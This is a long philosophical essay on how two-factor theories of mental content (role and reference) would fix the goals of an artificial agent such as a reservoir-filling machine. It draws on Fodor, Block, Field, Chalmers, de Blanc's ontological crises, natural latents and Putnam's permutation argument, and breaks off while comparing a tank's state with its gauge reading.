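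If Fodor and Lepore were right to leave role out of content altogether, we would have to describe goals by their targets alone. This fails for Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother. Jocasta was his mother, so a theory that considers only reference implies that he both wanted and didn't want the same thing. Fodor can reply that Oedipus was related in two different ways to a single content. But anyone explaining why Oedipus went through with the wedding would have to mention those two ways, and they would then serve the same purpose as role does in a two-factor theory. An engineer would also need them to predict how a machine that wants* "The reservoir is full of water" will respond to a message about H2O.

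### When role and reference don't match

Fodor also objected specifically to two-factor theories, in a passage from *Psychosemantics* (1987) that Senor (1992) quotes at length in *Two-factor theories, meaning holism, and intentionalistic psychology*. When Oscar's twin thinks "Water is wet", his thought is true, according to the causal part of the theory, if and only if XYZ is wet. But his thought has the same role as Oscar's. If role determines which proposition a thought expresses, the twin's thought must express the same proposition as Oscar's, which is true if and only if H2O is wet. So the theory seems to contradict itself. Worse, Fodor sees nothing in the theory to prevent a thought's causal connections from giving it the truth condition that dogs are animals while its role gives it the truth condition that grass is purple.

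Senor replies that no two-factor theorist should accept this description of the theory. If role and causal connections each supplied a truth condition, the theory would be even worse than Fodor claims. If the two conditions always held in the same cases, one of them would be superfluous. Otherwise, we would have to decide whether a belief was true when either condition held or only when both did. If either were enough, a traveler from Earth who looked at XYZ and thought "That's water" could be right. If both were necessary, someone's belief that some H2O was wet could be false even though the H2O was wet.

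In Block's and McGinn's own theories, conceptual role supplies no truth condition. McGinn represents a thought's content as an ordered pair of a truth condition, which comes from the theory of reference, and a conceptual role. Block holds that neither factor is sufficient for content without the other. Oscar and his twin can therefore have thoughts with the same role but different truth conditions without contradiction.

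I think this reply answers the charge of contradiction, but the definition of a two-factor theory still permits an odd sentence, one that plays the role "Grass is purple" plays for us and is true if and only if dogs are animals. We would have no idea what someone with such a sentence was thinking. Josefa Toribio makes a related criticism in *Twin Pleas* (1997). She argues that if the two dimensions of meaning are wholly independent, the theory loses the idea that much of our behavior is based on our interaction with the world.

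Block's partial answer is that role limits what kind of connection to the world can count as reference. In an example he takes from Kripke, the man behind the stories about Moses did none of the things attributed to him in the Bible, and was a traveling Egyptian fig merchant who made the stories up. Most people would say that Moses didn't do those things, not that Moses never existed. This suggests that the name refers to whoever stands at the start of the right causal chain, rather than to whoever fits the stories. For Block, this is a fact about how the name works in our thinking, so conceptual role determines that a causal theory is correct for "Moses", and history then determines whom the name picks out.

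Field's function can represent this aspect of role. On the supposition that the name "Moses" goes back to a fig merchant, someone who uses the name as Kripke describes has a high credence in "Moses existed", while someone who uses it for whoever fits the stories has a low one.

Role and reference can still fail to match in less bizarre cases than Fodor's. Suppose an installer connects the reservoir machine's depth gauge to the reservoir next door. The machine is confident that opening its own valve raises the level, so its credences link "The reservoir is full" to that valve. But its credence in the sentence depends on readings from the neighbor's reservoir. On a dry night it opens the valve and its own reservoir overflows, while the reading doesn't change. Saying that content has two factors doesn't settle whether the machine's goal is to fill its own reservoir or the neighbor's. To settle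 that, we would need a theory of reference that determines whether the gauge or the valve matters more.

This kind of mismatch is more troubling for goals than for beliefs, because we need to know which reservoir to fill to give the machine what it wants. For beliefs it looks harmless, since we can just say that the machine is mistaken about the water level. A machine that learns would probably correct some of the mismatch. After a few nights it would notice that the valve has no effect on the reading, and its credences would move closer to the facts about the neighbor's reservoir. This is a reason to expect fewer mismatches in agents that learn, but it doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't help with sentences that few readings bear on.

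### From role and world to reference

Block held that conceptual role determines a function from a thinker's context to what the thinker's words refer to. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, goes further and tries to ground reference in this function. He calls the view inferentialism, using "inference" broadly to include moves from perception to belief and from desire to intention. Field kept conceptual role and truth conditions apart, but Chalmers wants to explain truth conditions through conceptual role.

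The argument begins with a proposal Rudolf Carnap made in 1955. To find out what someone means by "horse", we can describe or picture many possible cases and ask whether each one includes a horse. The person can answer without having a definition. Similarly, philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge, but most agree that someone who gets the right time from a stopped clock doesn't know what time it is.

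Chalmers then generalizes from single cases to whole worlds. Suppose we describe a possible world as fully as necessary in a limited basic vocabulary that doesn't include the word "water". An ideal reasoner who supposed that this was the actual world could work out what "water" refers to just by thinking. If the description has H2O in the lakes and rain, the reasoner concludes that water is H2O, and if it has XYZ there, that water is XYZ. So the word's idealized inferential role gives it a referent for each way the world might turn out to be. Chalmers calls this function from possible worlds to referents the primary intension. Oscar and his twin share it, which makes it a kind of narrow content, but it gives H2O as the referent in Oscar's world and XYZ in his twin's.

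In Field's terms, the claim is about P(S|D), where D is a complete description of a world. This helps with the question, left open by Twin Earth, of whether the reservoir machine's "water" names the kind of liquid in the local lake or any liquid that gives the right readings. The table gives the machine's credence in "The reservoir is full of water" in each case.

| Supposition | "Water" names the lake's kind | "Water" names any liquid with the right readings |
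|---|---|---|
| The lake is H2O and the reservoir is full of H2O | 1 | 1 |
| The lake is H2O and the reservoir is full of XYZ | 0 | 1 |
| The lake is XYZ and the reservoir is full of XYZ | 1 | 1 |
| The lake is XYZ and the reservoir is full of H2O | 0 | 1 |

If the machine's credences match the middle column, its goal on Earth requires H2O and its copy's goal on Twin Earth requires XYZ. If they match the right-hand column, either liquid would meet either machine's goal. On Chalmers's view, the engineers could therefore work out what the goal requires from the machine's conditional credences and a description of its surroundings. But this only works if the machine can represent the suppositions, because a machine that can't represent the difference between H2O and XYZ has no credences that match one column and not the other.

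For some goals, the surroundings make no difference. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression "Twin-Earthable" if a twin who used it without deferring to other people could be referring to something else. "Water" is Twin-Earthable and "zero" isn't. So if a machine's goal is to find a prime number greater than a million, and no word in its goal sentence is Twin-Earthable, every duplicate of the machine has the same target.

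No human could think through a complete description of a world. Chalmers suggests that we could mostly rely on simpler inferences, including ones that further information can defeat. For example, we infer that someone lacks knowledge if their belief is false, and that they have knowledge if their belief is true and justified, unless it rests on a falsehood. With a modest set of such inferences, we can classify most cases.

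The theory must also specify which inferences to include. Chalmers excludes those that reflect mere opinion, like the inference from "bachelor" to "untidy", and keeps those that a person could justify without evidence. But whether an inference needs evidence seems to depend on what the thoughts in it mean, and meaning is what the theory is supposed to explain. Chalmers considers this the most serious objection. One suggested solution is to pick the inferences by a psychological feature, such as whether the person finds them compelling without relying on any other belief. Field avoids the problem by including all of a person's conditional credences, but this leads to the hyper-compositionality that Block described.

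A two-factor theorist can accept much of this argument and still deny that one factor is enough. The descriptions of possible worlds are themselves made of representations, and something has to connect their basic vocabulary to the world. Chalmers agrees, because inference relates mental states to one another, while truth conditions relate them to the world. If a theory used inference alone, we could permute what the representations stand for without changing their inferential roles. Chalmers therefore proposes that basic concepts, perhaps including those of space, time, color and consciousness, get their content in some other way, and that inference builds the rest on top of them. The concept of red, for instance, may get its content from experiences of redness.

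This basic tier helps, for example, to distinguish addition from Kripke's "quus". If the concept of a successor (the next whole number) already has its content, we can define addition for numbers of any size by a rule that quus sometimes breaks: adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the successor of n gives the successor of what you get by adding n.

The basic tier is also a second factor, although it covers fewer words than Field's theory of reference did. Chalmers offers no settled account of how the basic concepts get their content, and allows that there may be no purely physical account. In the reservoir machine, the obvious candidates for basic representations are those closest to its gauges. If the installer connects the depth gauge to the reservoir next door, we need to know which reservoir those representations are about before we can work out anything else about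 the machine's goal.

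## Whether a role can stay the same through learning and across agents

Suppose the engineers give the reservoir machine a sensor for clarity. The machine's credence in "The reservoir is full of water", given that the liquid is clear, is 0.9. Then it learns that a clear solvent has leaked in, and this conditional credence falls to 0.4. For Field, the sentence's role is the pattern of its credences on every supposition, so the role has changed, and with it the internal side of the machine's goal. But it would be more natural to say that the machine has only learned something about its reservoir.

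The change also affects sentences that aren't about liquids. Suppose the machine gave the leak a credence of 0.02 before the lesson and treats leaks as independent of the weather. Its credence in rain is 0.25 both before and after the lesson. But its credence in rain changes on the contrived supposition that there is either both rain and a leak or neither. Before the lesson, the machine gives 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 to both and 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735 to neither, so its credence in rain on this supposition is 0.005/0.74, or about 0.007. Once it is certain of the leak, the figure is 1. For any sentence that the machine is still unsure of after the lesson, a similar change can be found by supposing either that the sentence and the lesson are both true or both false, or that exactly one of them is true. So if a role is the whole pattern, every lesson changes practically every role.

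Roles differ between agents for the same reason. Block imagines two people with an inner word "tiger", only one of whom is prepared to infer "dangerous" from it. It is unclear whether they have different concepts or just disagree about tigers, and the same question arises if they differ over whether a tiger is an animal. Philosophers call this the problem of collateral information, because some of the inferences people make with a word seem to reflect facts they have learned rather than the word's meaning. Block points out that counting only the inferences that define a word leaves too few to tell words apart, since the inferences that might define "cat" would give "dog" the same meaning. Adding that a cat is not a dog would separate the two words, but only within one person's language.

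The alternative is to count every inference, a position called meaning holism. Fodor and Lepore say it implies that no two people ever share a belief, that nobody can translate anything, and that nobody can change their mind, because the belief a person gives up and the belief that replaces it are never about the same question. They call these doctrines outlandish, though not incoherent. Holism has an equally odd consequence for goals, since a machine's goal would change whenever it learned anything.

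### What conditioning does to roles

Learning does preserve one thing. By Field's criterion, sentences that share a role still share it after any lesson E, because the agent's new credences are its old ones on longer suppositions:

$$P_E(A\mid C)=P(A\mid C\wedge E)$$

Nearly all the numbers change, but they change together.

Two sentences with different roles can also come to share one. Earlier, on the supposition that its analyzer had found no hydrogen, the machine had a credence of 0.9 in "The reservoir is full of water" and 0.01 in "The reservoir is full of H2O". If the first sentence is true in every case where the second is, the machine gives 0.01 to both being true, 0.1 to neither, and 0.89 to only the first. It then learns for certain that the two sentences are either both true or both false. This rules out the cases that had the 0.89, so on the same supposition each sentence now has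 a credence of 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. The two credences are also equal on every other supposition, because the machine is certain that the sentences have the same truth value.

Strict conditioning, which raises the credence of whatever the agent learns to 1, can therefore merge two roles but never split one. This is a special case of the problem Rescorla (2024) raises in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, that an agent who updates only by the ratio formula can never lose a certainty, including one it gained from earlier evidence, and so risks staying certain of something that later evidence overwhelmingly opposes. Suppose the laboratory's report about water and H2O was wrong. Before the report, wanting* a reservoir full of water and wanting* one full of H2O were different internal states. Afterward they are the same state, and no further evidence can separate them.

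When an agent becomes certain of E, the supposition that E is false becomes abnormal on the formula above, so E joins the agent's assumption set. Each certainty moves the agent closer to the extreme case that Leblanc and Morgan described, where the assumption set settles every question and only two roles are left. Over a lifetime, an agent could move far toward that case.

An agent doesn't have to learn like this. It can keep its old credences under suppositions that contradict E, so that it can still reason about what would be true if the laboratory were wrong. It can also use Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, which lets a lesson raise a credence to 0.9999 rather than 1. If no lesson creates or removes a certainty, the same pairs of sentences share a role before and after learning.

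This keeps the goal sentence distinct from its neighbors, but it doesn't keep the sentence's role the same. For that, we need to find something that stays the same as an agent learns and from one agent to another.

### Roles before any evidence

One candidate for defining a sentence's role is the agent's ur-prior, the credence function it would have before any evidence. The machine's ur-prior already included both of its credences for water, 0.9 given that the liquid is clear and 0.4 given that it is clear and a clear solvent has leaked in. Learning about the leak only moved the machine from the first credence to the second. If we define a sentence's role by the ur-prior, conditioning cannot change it.

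Defining roles by ur-priors also handles some differences in collateral information. Suppose Ana and Ben both started with a credence of 0.5 that a given tiger is dangerous, and 0.95 on the supposition that tigers have attacked villages. Ana has read about such attacks and Ben hasn't, so her credence is now 0.95 and his is still 0.5. Their ur-priors are the same, so "tiger" has the same role for both. But if Ben had started at 0.2, the word would have different roles for them, even if they later read everything about tigers and came to agree completely.

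Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, uses conditional credences to distinguish changes of belief from changes of concept. He is answering Quine's argument that people can hold any statement true whatever happens if they adjust enough of their other beliefs, and that no statement is immune to revision. In Chalmers's example, Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. When he is shown a tidy unmarried man of 25, he replies that the man isn't a bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. When he is shown a man of 35 with a spotless apartment, he points to the mess in the man's sock drawer.

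To find out whether Fred has changed what he means by "bachelor", Chalmers asks what credence Fred gave to "All bachelors are untidy", before he saw the 25-year-old, on the supposition that such a man existed. If it was high, Fred's concept was unusual all along. If it was low, his later confidence breaks the rule that new credences should equal old conditional ones. A fully rational person breaks this rule for a sentence only if the sentence's content has changed. (Chalmers sets aside sentences such as "It is raining now", which express different things at different times.)

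The engineers could apply this test to the reservoir machine by saving its credences every night. Its saved credence in water given clear liquid and a leak is 0.4. If its credence in water given clear liquid is also 0.4 after the leak, the machine seems to have learned a fact and kept its concept. If that credence is 0.95 instead, either the machine has reasoned badly or "water" has come to cover the solvent.

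Real machines only approximate Bayesian reasoning, so some mismatches will be errors rather than changes in content. A match doesn't guarantee that the content is constant. If the owners ship the machine to Twin Earth, its credences might still match while the reference of "water" slowly shifts. The test also assumes that the words describing the evidence keep their meanings, since otherwise the saved figure concerns a different supposition. Chalmers admits that an earlier version of his test, which used complete descriptions of possible worlds, needed a separate criterion for its basic vocabulary. He thinks using ordinary evidence may reduce the problem.

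Exact duplicates raise another difficulty for the ur-prior. Suppose one machine started with a credence of 0.9 and then learned about the leak, while another was built this morning with a credence of 0.4, and the two are now exact duplicates. They will respond to every future reading in the same way. If roles depend on the credences an agent actually started with, "water" has different roles for the two machines, but duplicates share the internal factor by definition. We could instead reconstruct the ur-prior from a machine's present state, including its stored records of past evidence, so that duplicates would have the same one. But a machine that discards its evidence after updating has no such records, and many different ur-priors could have led to its present credences.

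Block raises a more basic objection, which is that conditioning only redistributes credence among hypotheses the agent can already represent. If the machine can't represent solvents, its ur-prior contains no credence in water conditional on a solvent leak. Something other than conditioning has to add the new variable and choose credences for it. Block isn't persuaded by Harman's separate complaint that Bayesians never really change their minds and only go from a credence of 0.67 to one of 0.52, because for a Bayesian that is what changing one's mind is.

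The ur-prior preserves the internal side of a goal while the agent chooses among hypotheses it can already state, but not when the agent invents a new one. It seems better to accept this limit than to say that the real ur-prior covers every hypothesis the machine might ever represent. On that view, the present role of "water" depends on suppositions the machine can't yet entertain, so that role poorly explains what the machine does now.

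### Nearly the same role

Block suggests asking how similar two roles are, rather than whether they are the same. Decision theorists likewise replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. On Block's view, the machine's goal after the leak is very similar to its goal before.

There are ways to put numbers on this. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) is about translating between human language and the messages that artificial agents send each other. It treats a message's meaning as the beliefs the message would give a Bayesian listener about the speaker's situation, and measures how far apart two messages are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those beliefs, averaged over contexts. For probability distributions p and q, the divergence is

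$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p is 0 if the two are the same, and it grows as q becomes a worse substitute for p. We can use it to compare roles one supposition at a time. If p gives a claim a credence of 0.9, the divergence is about 0.016 bits when q gives it 0.85 and about 0.79 bits when q gives it 0.4.

But small differences add up. If the machine's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in ten steps of 0.05, no step is larger than 0.016 bits, so each night's role is very similar to the last. A goal could change a lot this way without ever failing a nightly check.

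Averages can also hide the differences that matter most for goals. Suppose two machines have almost identical credences, except on the supposition that the lake is H2O and the reservoir is full of XYZ. On that supposition, one has a credence of 0.99 in "The reservoir is full of water" and the other has 0.01, a difference of 6.5 bits. If the average gives this supposition a weight of one in a million, the difference adds only 0.0000065 bits. But on Chalmers's account of reference, a machine's credence on this supposition helps determine whether XYZ would satisfy its goal. So the two machines could have goals that different liquids would satisfy, even though the average difference between their credences is tiny.

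Senor discusses Fodor's objection to the idea that two people could "more or less" share a belief. Two baseball fans say that Shawon Dunston should be the starting shortstop in the All-Star game. One counts it in Dunston's favor that he plays mostly on natural grass, where fielding is harder, and the other thinks this is irrelevant. If holism is true, they can't both believe exactly what the sentence expresses, so it may seem that one of them doesn't really have the belief. Senor answers that the ordinary description is true of both, because it covers a family of similar beliefs and each fan has one of them. The boundaries of the family are vague, but so are our everyday judgments about who shares a belief. We aren't sure, for example, whether a two-year-old who says that Mommy is going to have a baby believes the same thing as her ten-year-old sister.

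Fodor and Lepore give a more damaging reply in their 1992 book on holism. They argue that similarity of content presupposes identity of content. Two beliefs about tigers are similar if they are connected to many of the same other beliefs, but those other beliefs are "the same" only if they have the same content, and according to holism no two people's beliefs do. The divergence formula has the same problem because it requires matching Ana's suppositions with Ben's, the requirement that limited Field's criterion to one person at a time.

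This is a good reply to anyone who offers similarity as a complete theory of shared content, but it is weaker where something else provides the matching. The registers match when we compare the machine with its own saved copy, and we can at least match suppositions about readings when we compare two machines with identical sensors.

For some purposes, we don't need shared roles. Senor points out that many psychological laws don't mention any particular content. For example, if you want P and believe that you won't get it unless Q, you will, other things being equal, do what you can to bring about Q. This applies to people who want ice cream and people who want cake, even if no two of them mean quite the same thing by "cake". The expected utility rule is equally general, so we can explain why the machine opened its valve without finding another agent that shares its goal. But we need some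 standard of sameness to give a goal to a second machine or to check that a machine still has its original goal. Similarity of role shows only that the machine has kept the internal side of the goal to some degree, and how much is enough depends on what the goal is for.

### Shared reference

Field accepts holism about roles and relies on the other factor, reference, to compare what different people think. As Edwards explains, people with different conceptual schemes may still refer to the same things, which lets us compare their theories. Ana and Ben can disagree about whether tigers are dangerous because both are talking about tigers. Block says something similar about Fodor's example of a blind person who shares Fodor's concept of water. Their concepts may have similar roles at some very abstract level, but Block agrees that their reference to the same stuff is "probably the main thing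 here".

This works well for the solvent. The machine's "water" refers to the same liquid before and after the leak, so its goal has the same target. It also allows for new hypotheses, since a machine that invents a variable for solvents can go on referring to water as it did before. (If a word only partially refers to each of two things, as Field once thought of Newton's "mass", the comparison is less clean.)

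But the goal's internal role has still changed. Field has shown how a goal can survive this change, which is enough if we only care about what ends up in the reservoir. This doesn't explain why the machine ignores a message about H2O, because the goals of filling the reservoir with water and with H2O have the same target. Some goals also have no reference for two agents to share. Two witch-hunters seem to have the same goal even though there are no witches, so whatever they have in common must be internal.

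Field's later deflationism causes a further problem. If we can say what someone else's word refers to only by first translating it into our own, then shared reference can't justify the translation. Field could appeal to shared reference in 1977, when he still hoped for a causal theory of reference, but as a deflationist he would need another way to find the translation.

### Carrying a utility function into a new model

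De Blanc's 2011 paper offers a procedure for finding one. It starts from what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its model of the world and its utility function is no longer defined. For example, a machine that understands classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it represents as the motion of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate anything.

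De Blanc considers models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent's action determines the probability of moving to each state, and the resulting state determines the probability of each sensor reading. Let $T_0^x$ be the old model's table of probabilities for moving between states after action x, and $A_0$ its table of probabilities for readings. $T_1^x$ and $A_1$ are the new model's tables. The agent needs a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model. It can then value a state of the new model at the average utility of the old model's states, weighted by that distribution.

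To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones, and chooses the pair that minimizes

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

where D adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences column by column. The first term is small if the agent can predict the results of its actions in the new model by translating into the old one, predicting there, and translating back. The second is small if the translated states produce the right readings. The other two terms make the same demands in the opposite direction. (The paper's displayed formula has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which would multiply tables of incompatible sizes. Its text describes the version above.)

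The paper's example is an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times, and this is the best map it found, rounded slightly:

| New square | Old square it maps to |
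|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, which is surely what the agent should want.

The result is less clear if we change the goal. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. In the old model, that square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new model, those descriptions fit different squares. De Blanc's map assigns a utility of 1 to square 4, which is one step from the right end, and about 0.5 to square 3. That may be a reasonable choice, but the original utility function gave no reason to prefer one description over the other.

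This is a form of similarity of role, and it has an answer to Fodor and Lepore: both models use the same actions and readings, so those are matched from the start, and the hidden states are matched by how they connect actions to readings. If the models have nearly the same structure, the goal keeps most of its internal role. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It isn't practical for large models and doesn't apply if the agent gets new sensors. The search that produced its best result sometimes stopped at worse maps, and there is no proof that another agent, or even the same agent on another run, would choose the same translation.

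### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove something of this kind in *Natural Latents*. They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

Suppose the reservoir has sampling stations at its north and south ends. Alice's latent is which of two liquids the reservoir holds, and Bob's may be something quite different. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of readings, and that each latent satisfies mediation, which means that once you know the latent's value, the readings at one station carry no further information about the readings at the other. Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee,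 whatever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if her latent also satisfies redundancy, meaning that you could work out its value from either station's readings alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions natural.

The exact case has a short proof. Given any value of Bob's latent, the two stations' readings are independent, so the liquid Alice infers from the north station is independent of the liquid she infers from the south. But by redundancy, she always infers the same liquid from both. Something can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so for each value of Bob's latent, there is only one liquid that Alice could infer.

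For the converse, Bob is free to use the north station's readings as his latent, since they trivially satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use, it must be a function of those readings, and likewise of the south station's. That is redundancy. (The theorem has to assume that Alice's own latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise she could use a constant, which is a function of anything.)

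If Alice's utility depends on her latent, Bob can now calculate that utility from his own latent. In the exact case, Bob's translation of "The reservoir is full of water" also has the same credence as Alice's sentence on every supposition about the readings. This is Field's criterion applied to two agents, at least for the suppositions they share. So a goal can keep its internal side when it moves from one agent to another.

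In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty that remain. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it leaves at most twice as much uncertainty about Alice's latent as one station does. Suppose the two liquids are equally likely, and each station identifies the liquid correctly 99.9 percent of the time. One station then leaves 0.011 bits, so the bound is about 0.023 bits, which is a strong guarantee. If each station is right only 90 percent of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits and the bound is 0.94 bits, which guarantees almost nothing because there was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with.

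Combining observations can make a quantity approximately natural. A single roll of a die gives little information about whether the die is biased, but 500 rolls give a lot. If Alice divides 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500, the bias is approximately natural because each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it and the batches are independent once it is known. Temperature is another of the paper's examples, because well-separated parts of a gas in equilibrium all have the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent.

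*Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to human values, which people express in terms of their own high-level concepts. To pursue those values, an AI system would need to connect its own goals to matching concepts, not just track what people say about their goals. The theorem gives conditions under which a matching concept must be available, but someone would still have to find it.

The theorem assumes shared predictions, which is a serious limitation for an agent that learns. When the reservoir machine learns about the solvent, its predictions about later readings change, so the theorem doesn't directly compare the machine before and after. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, warns that near agreement may not be enough either. A machine might give odds of $2^{50}$ to 1 against a hypothesis on which its readings have a completely different structure.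 Its predictions are then almost exactly those of a machine that has never considered the hypothesis. But fifty independent observations, each twice as likely if the hypothesis is true, would bring the odds to even, and a latent that was natural before might no longer be natural.

The post *a robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* covers some of these cases. It considers an agent that takes a weighted average of several models' predictions, and shows that if a latent stays natural however the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model. Learning which model is right mostly means changing the weights. So if "which liquid is in the reservoir" passes this test across all the machine's models of leaks and solvents, a goal that depends on it can survive learning which model is right. The right model must still be among the machine's options, so Block's point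 about new hypotheses applies here too.

Many quantities aren't natural latents. An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be read off each observation separately and accounts for everything the observations have in common. Wentworth's earlier example of killings that nobody reports fails this test, because most observations contain no trace of them. An agent that wants nobody to be killed might still carry that goal over correctly into a new model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

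## What an agent's credences leave open about its goal's target

Suppose the reservoir machine stops learning, so that the role of its goal sentence stays fixed. An engineer prints out the machine's whole credence function P and its utility function, and tries to work out from them what would satisfy the machine's goal. They narrow the answer down a good deal, but leave several gaps that need different remedies.

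One gap concerns the machine's surroundings. The machine's duplicate on Twin Earth would produce the same printout, but if Putnam is right, its goal would have a different target. Likewise, if a manufacturer installs two copies at different lakes in the same county and they happen to get the same readings, their printouts match, but each machine's goal concerns its own reservoir. If Chalmers is right about how credences and surroundings determine reference, the engineer can close this gap by finding out where the machine is. The other gaps can remain even when the engineer knows the machine's location.

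### Two tanks

Consider a smaller machine whose inner language has only two basic sentences, L and R. There are two tanks, one to the east of a pump house and one to the west. L is true if one of them is full, and R is true if the other one is. The tanks share a supply pipe, so they are usually in the same state:

| | R | not R |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| not L | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The machine's credence in each sentence is 0.5, and P(R|L) is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the machine treats the states of the two tanks as correlated. But if we swap the letters L and R everywhere, the table stays the same, and so does every conditional credence calculated from it. For example, P(L | L or R) and P(R | L or R) are both 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

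Suppose the machine's goal sentence is L. The printout fits equally well whether the goal is for the east tank to be full or the west one. A second machine with R as its goal sentence would give a printout that differs from the first only in which letter appears where.

Field's criterion doesn't rule this out. It gives L and R different roles, but it doesn't determine which role belongs to the east tank. On the supposition that L is true and R is false, L has credence 1 and R has credence 0. This difference matters to the machine, which would rather have L true alone than R true alone. But the supposition that separates the two sentences contains L. If we exchange the letters, we get the supposition that R is true and L is false, on which R has credence 1 and L has credence 0. Block's example of "cat" and "dog" has the same limit.

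(The two square roots of −1 are in the same position. They are different numbers, since each is the negative of the other, but if we exchange i and −i throughout, every true equation of complex arithmetic stays true.)

One more sentence can break the symmetry. Suppose the machine also has a sentence for a week without rain, and that conditional on that sentence its credence is 0.3 in L and 0.45 in R. An engineer who knows that the east tank leaks can then match L with the east tank. But the engineer has assumed that the new sentence is about dry weeks, and so has used one sentence's reference to work out another's.

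Exact symmetries are probably rare in a world model with thousands of variables, since a single uneven credence would break the symmetry. Near-symmetries are a bigger worry. If the two credences for a dry week were 0.3 and 0.301, the wrong match would fit the facts about leaks almost as well as the right one.

### Reshuffled references

Putnam's permutation argument works even if P has no symmetry at all. Give the machine a name for the east tank, "East", and a predicate, "is full". Then reinterpret both so that the tank and the Eiffel Tower trade places:

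| | Ordinary reading | Reshuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
| "East" denotes | the east tank | the Eiffel Tower |
| "Is full" applies to the tower when | the tower is full | the east tank is full |
| "Is full" applies to the tank when | the east tank is full | the tower is full |
| "East is full" is true when | the east tank is full | the east tank is full |

The two changes cancel out, so the sentence has the same truth value on both readings. Putnam proves a general version in the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). If we reshuffle the things that exist in each possible world, and reinterpret every predicate to apply to whatever has taken the place of the things it used to apply to, the same sentences remain true in every world. The proof requires only that, in at least one world, some predicate applies to some things and not to others, since otherwise no reshuffling would change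 what any predicate applies to. Putnam's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) retells, reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.

If a reinterpretation keeps every sentence's truth value the same, the machine's credences are exactly as accurate as before. We might score a credence by the square of its distance from the sentence's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A credence of 0.9 in a true sentence then scores 0.01, whether the sentence is about the tank or the tower. So we can't find the right references by choosing the interpretation that makes the machine's credences most accurate.

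The reshuffled goal sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as the original, so anyone who wants to satisfy the goal should still fill the east tank. The argument casts doubt only on whether the goal is *about* the tank. That could still matter. If a machine's goal is that Ana be happy, it would be very odd if there were no fact about whether the machine cares about Ana or about a teapot that counts as "happy" whenever she is happy.

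A looser form of the argument does threaten targets. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, introduces it with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The name then refers to whoever did those things, if anybody did. Lewis thinks this is a good account of how new words get their reference from old ones. But if we extend it to the whole vocabulary at once, the words refer to whatever makes the speaker's total theory true. Any consistent theory then comes out true as long as the world contains enough things, because we can always find referents for its words that make it true. Lewis traces the point to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who made it against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

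Van Fraassen (1997), in another paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, gives an example. The only nonlogical word in the language is "water", and the theory implies that infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, and every sample of water is a finite collection of them, then the theory is false when "water" refers to water. But if nothing fixes what "water" refers to, we can make the theory true by finding infinitely many other things for the word to cover.

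A machine with a stuck gauge may be certain that its tank is full when the tank is dry. If its words refer to whatever makes its opinions true, then "The tank is full" is true, and the dry tank satisfies its goal. The machine could never be wrong about having achieved its goal. Interpreting its words as being about numbers would not help, because "The tank is full on Tuesday" would then be a mathematical truth or falsehood, which opening the valve on Monday could not change.

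The form of the argument that swaps the tank with the tower preserves the sentence's truth conditions in every possible world. The looser form preserves only the truth of what the machine now accepts, so it can change the target to almost anything.

### The tank or the gauge

A goal sentence might also stand for a sensor reading instead of the state of the world that the sensor measures. As we saw earlier, reliability alone couldn't settle which one it stands for. The machine's conditional credences are more help, because the machine can suppose that the sensor is wrong.

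Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.5 that the tank is full. It expects the gauge to be right 98 percent of the time if nobody has tampered with it, and to always read full if somebody has.

| Supposition | Credence that the tank is full | Credence that the gauge reads full |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge reads full and nobody has tampered with it | 0.98 | 1 |
| The gauge reads full and somebody has tampered with it | 0.5 | 1 |

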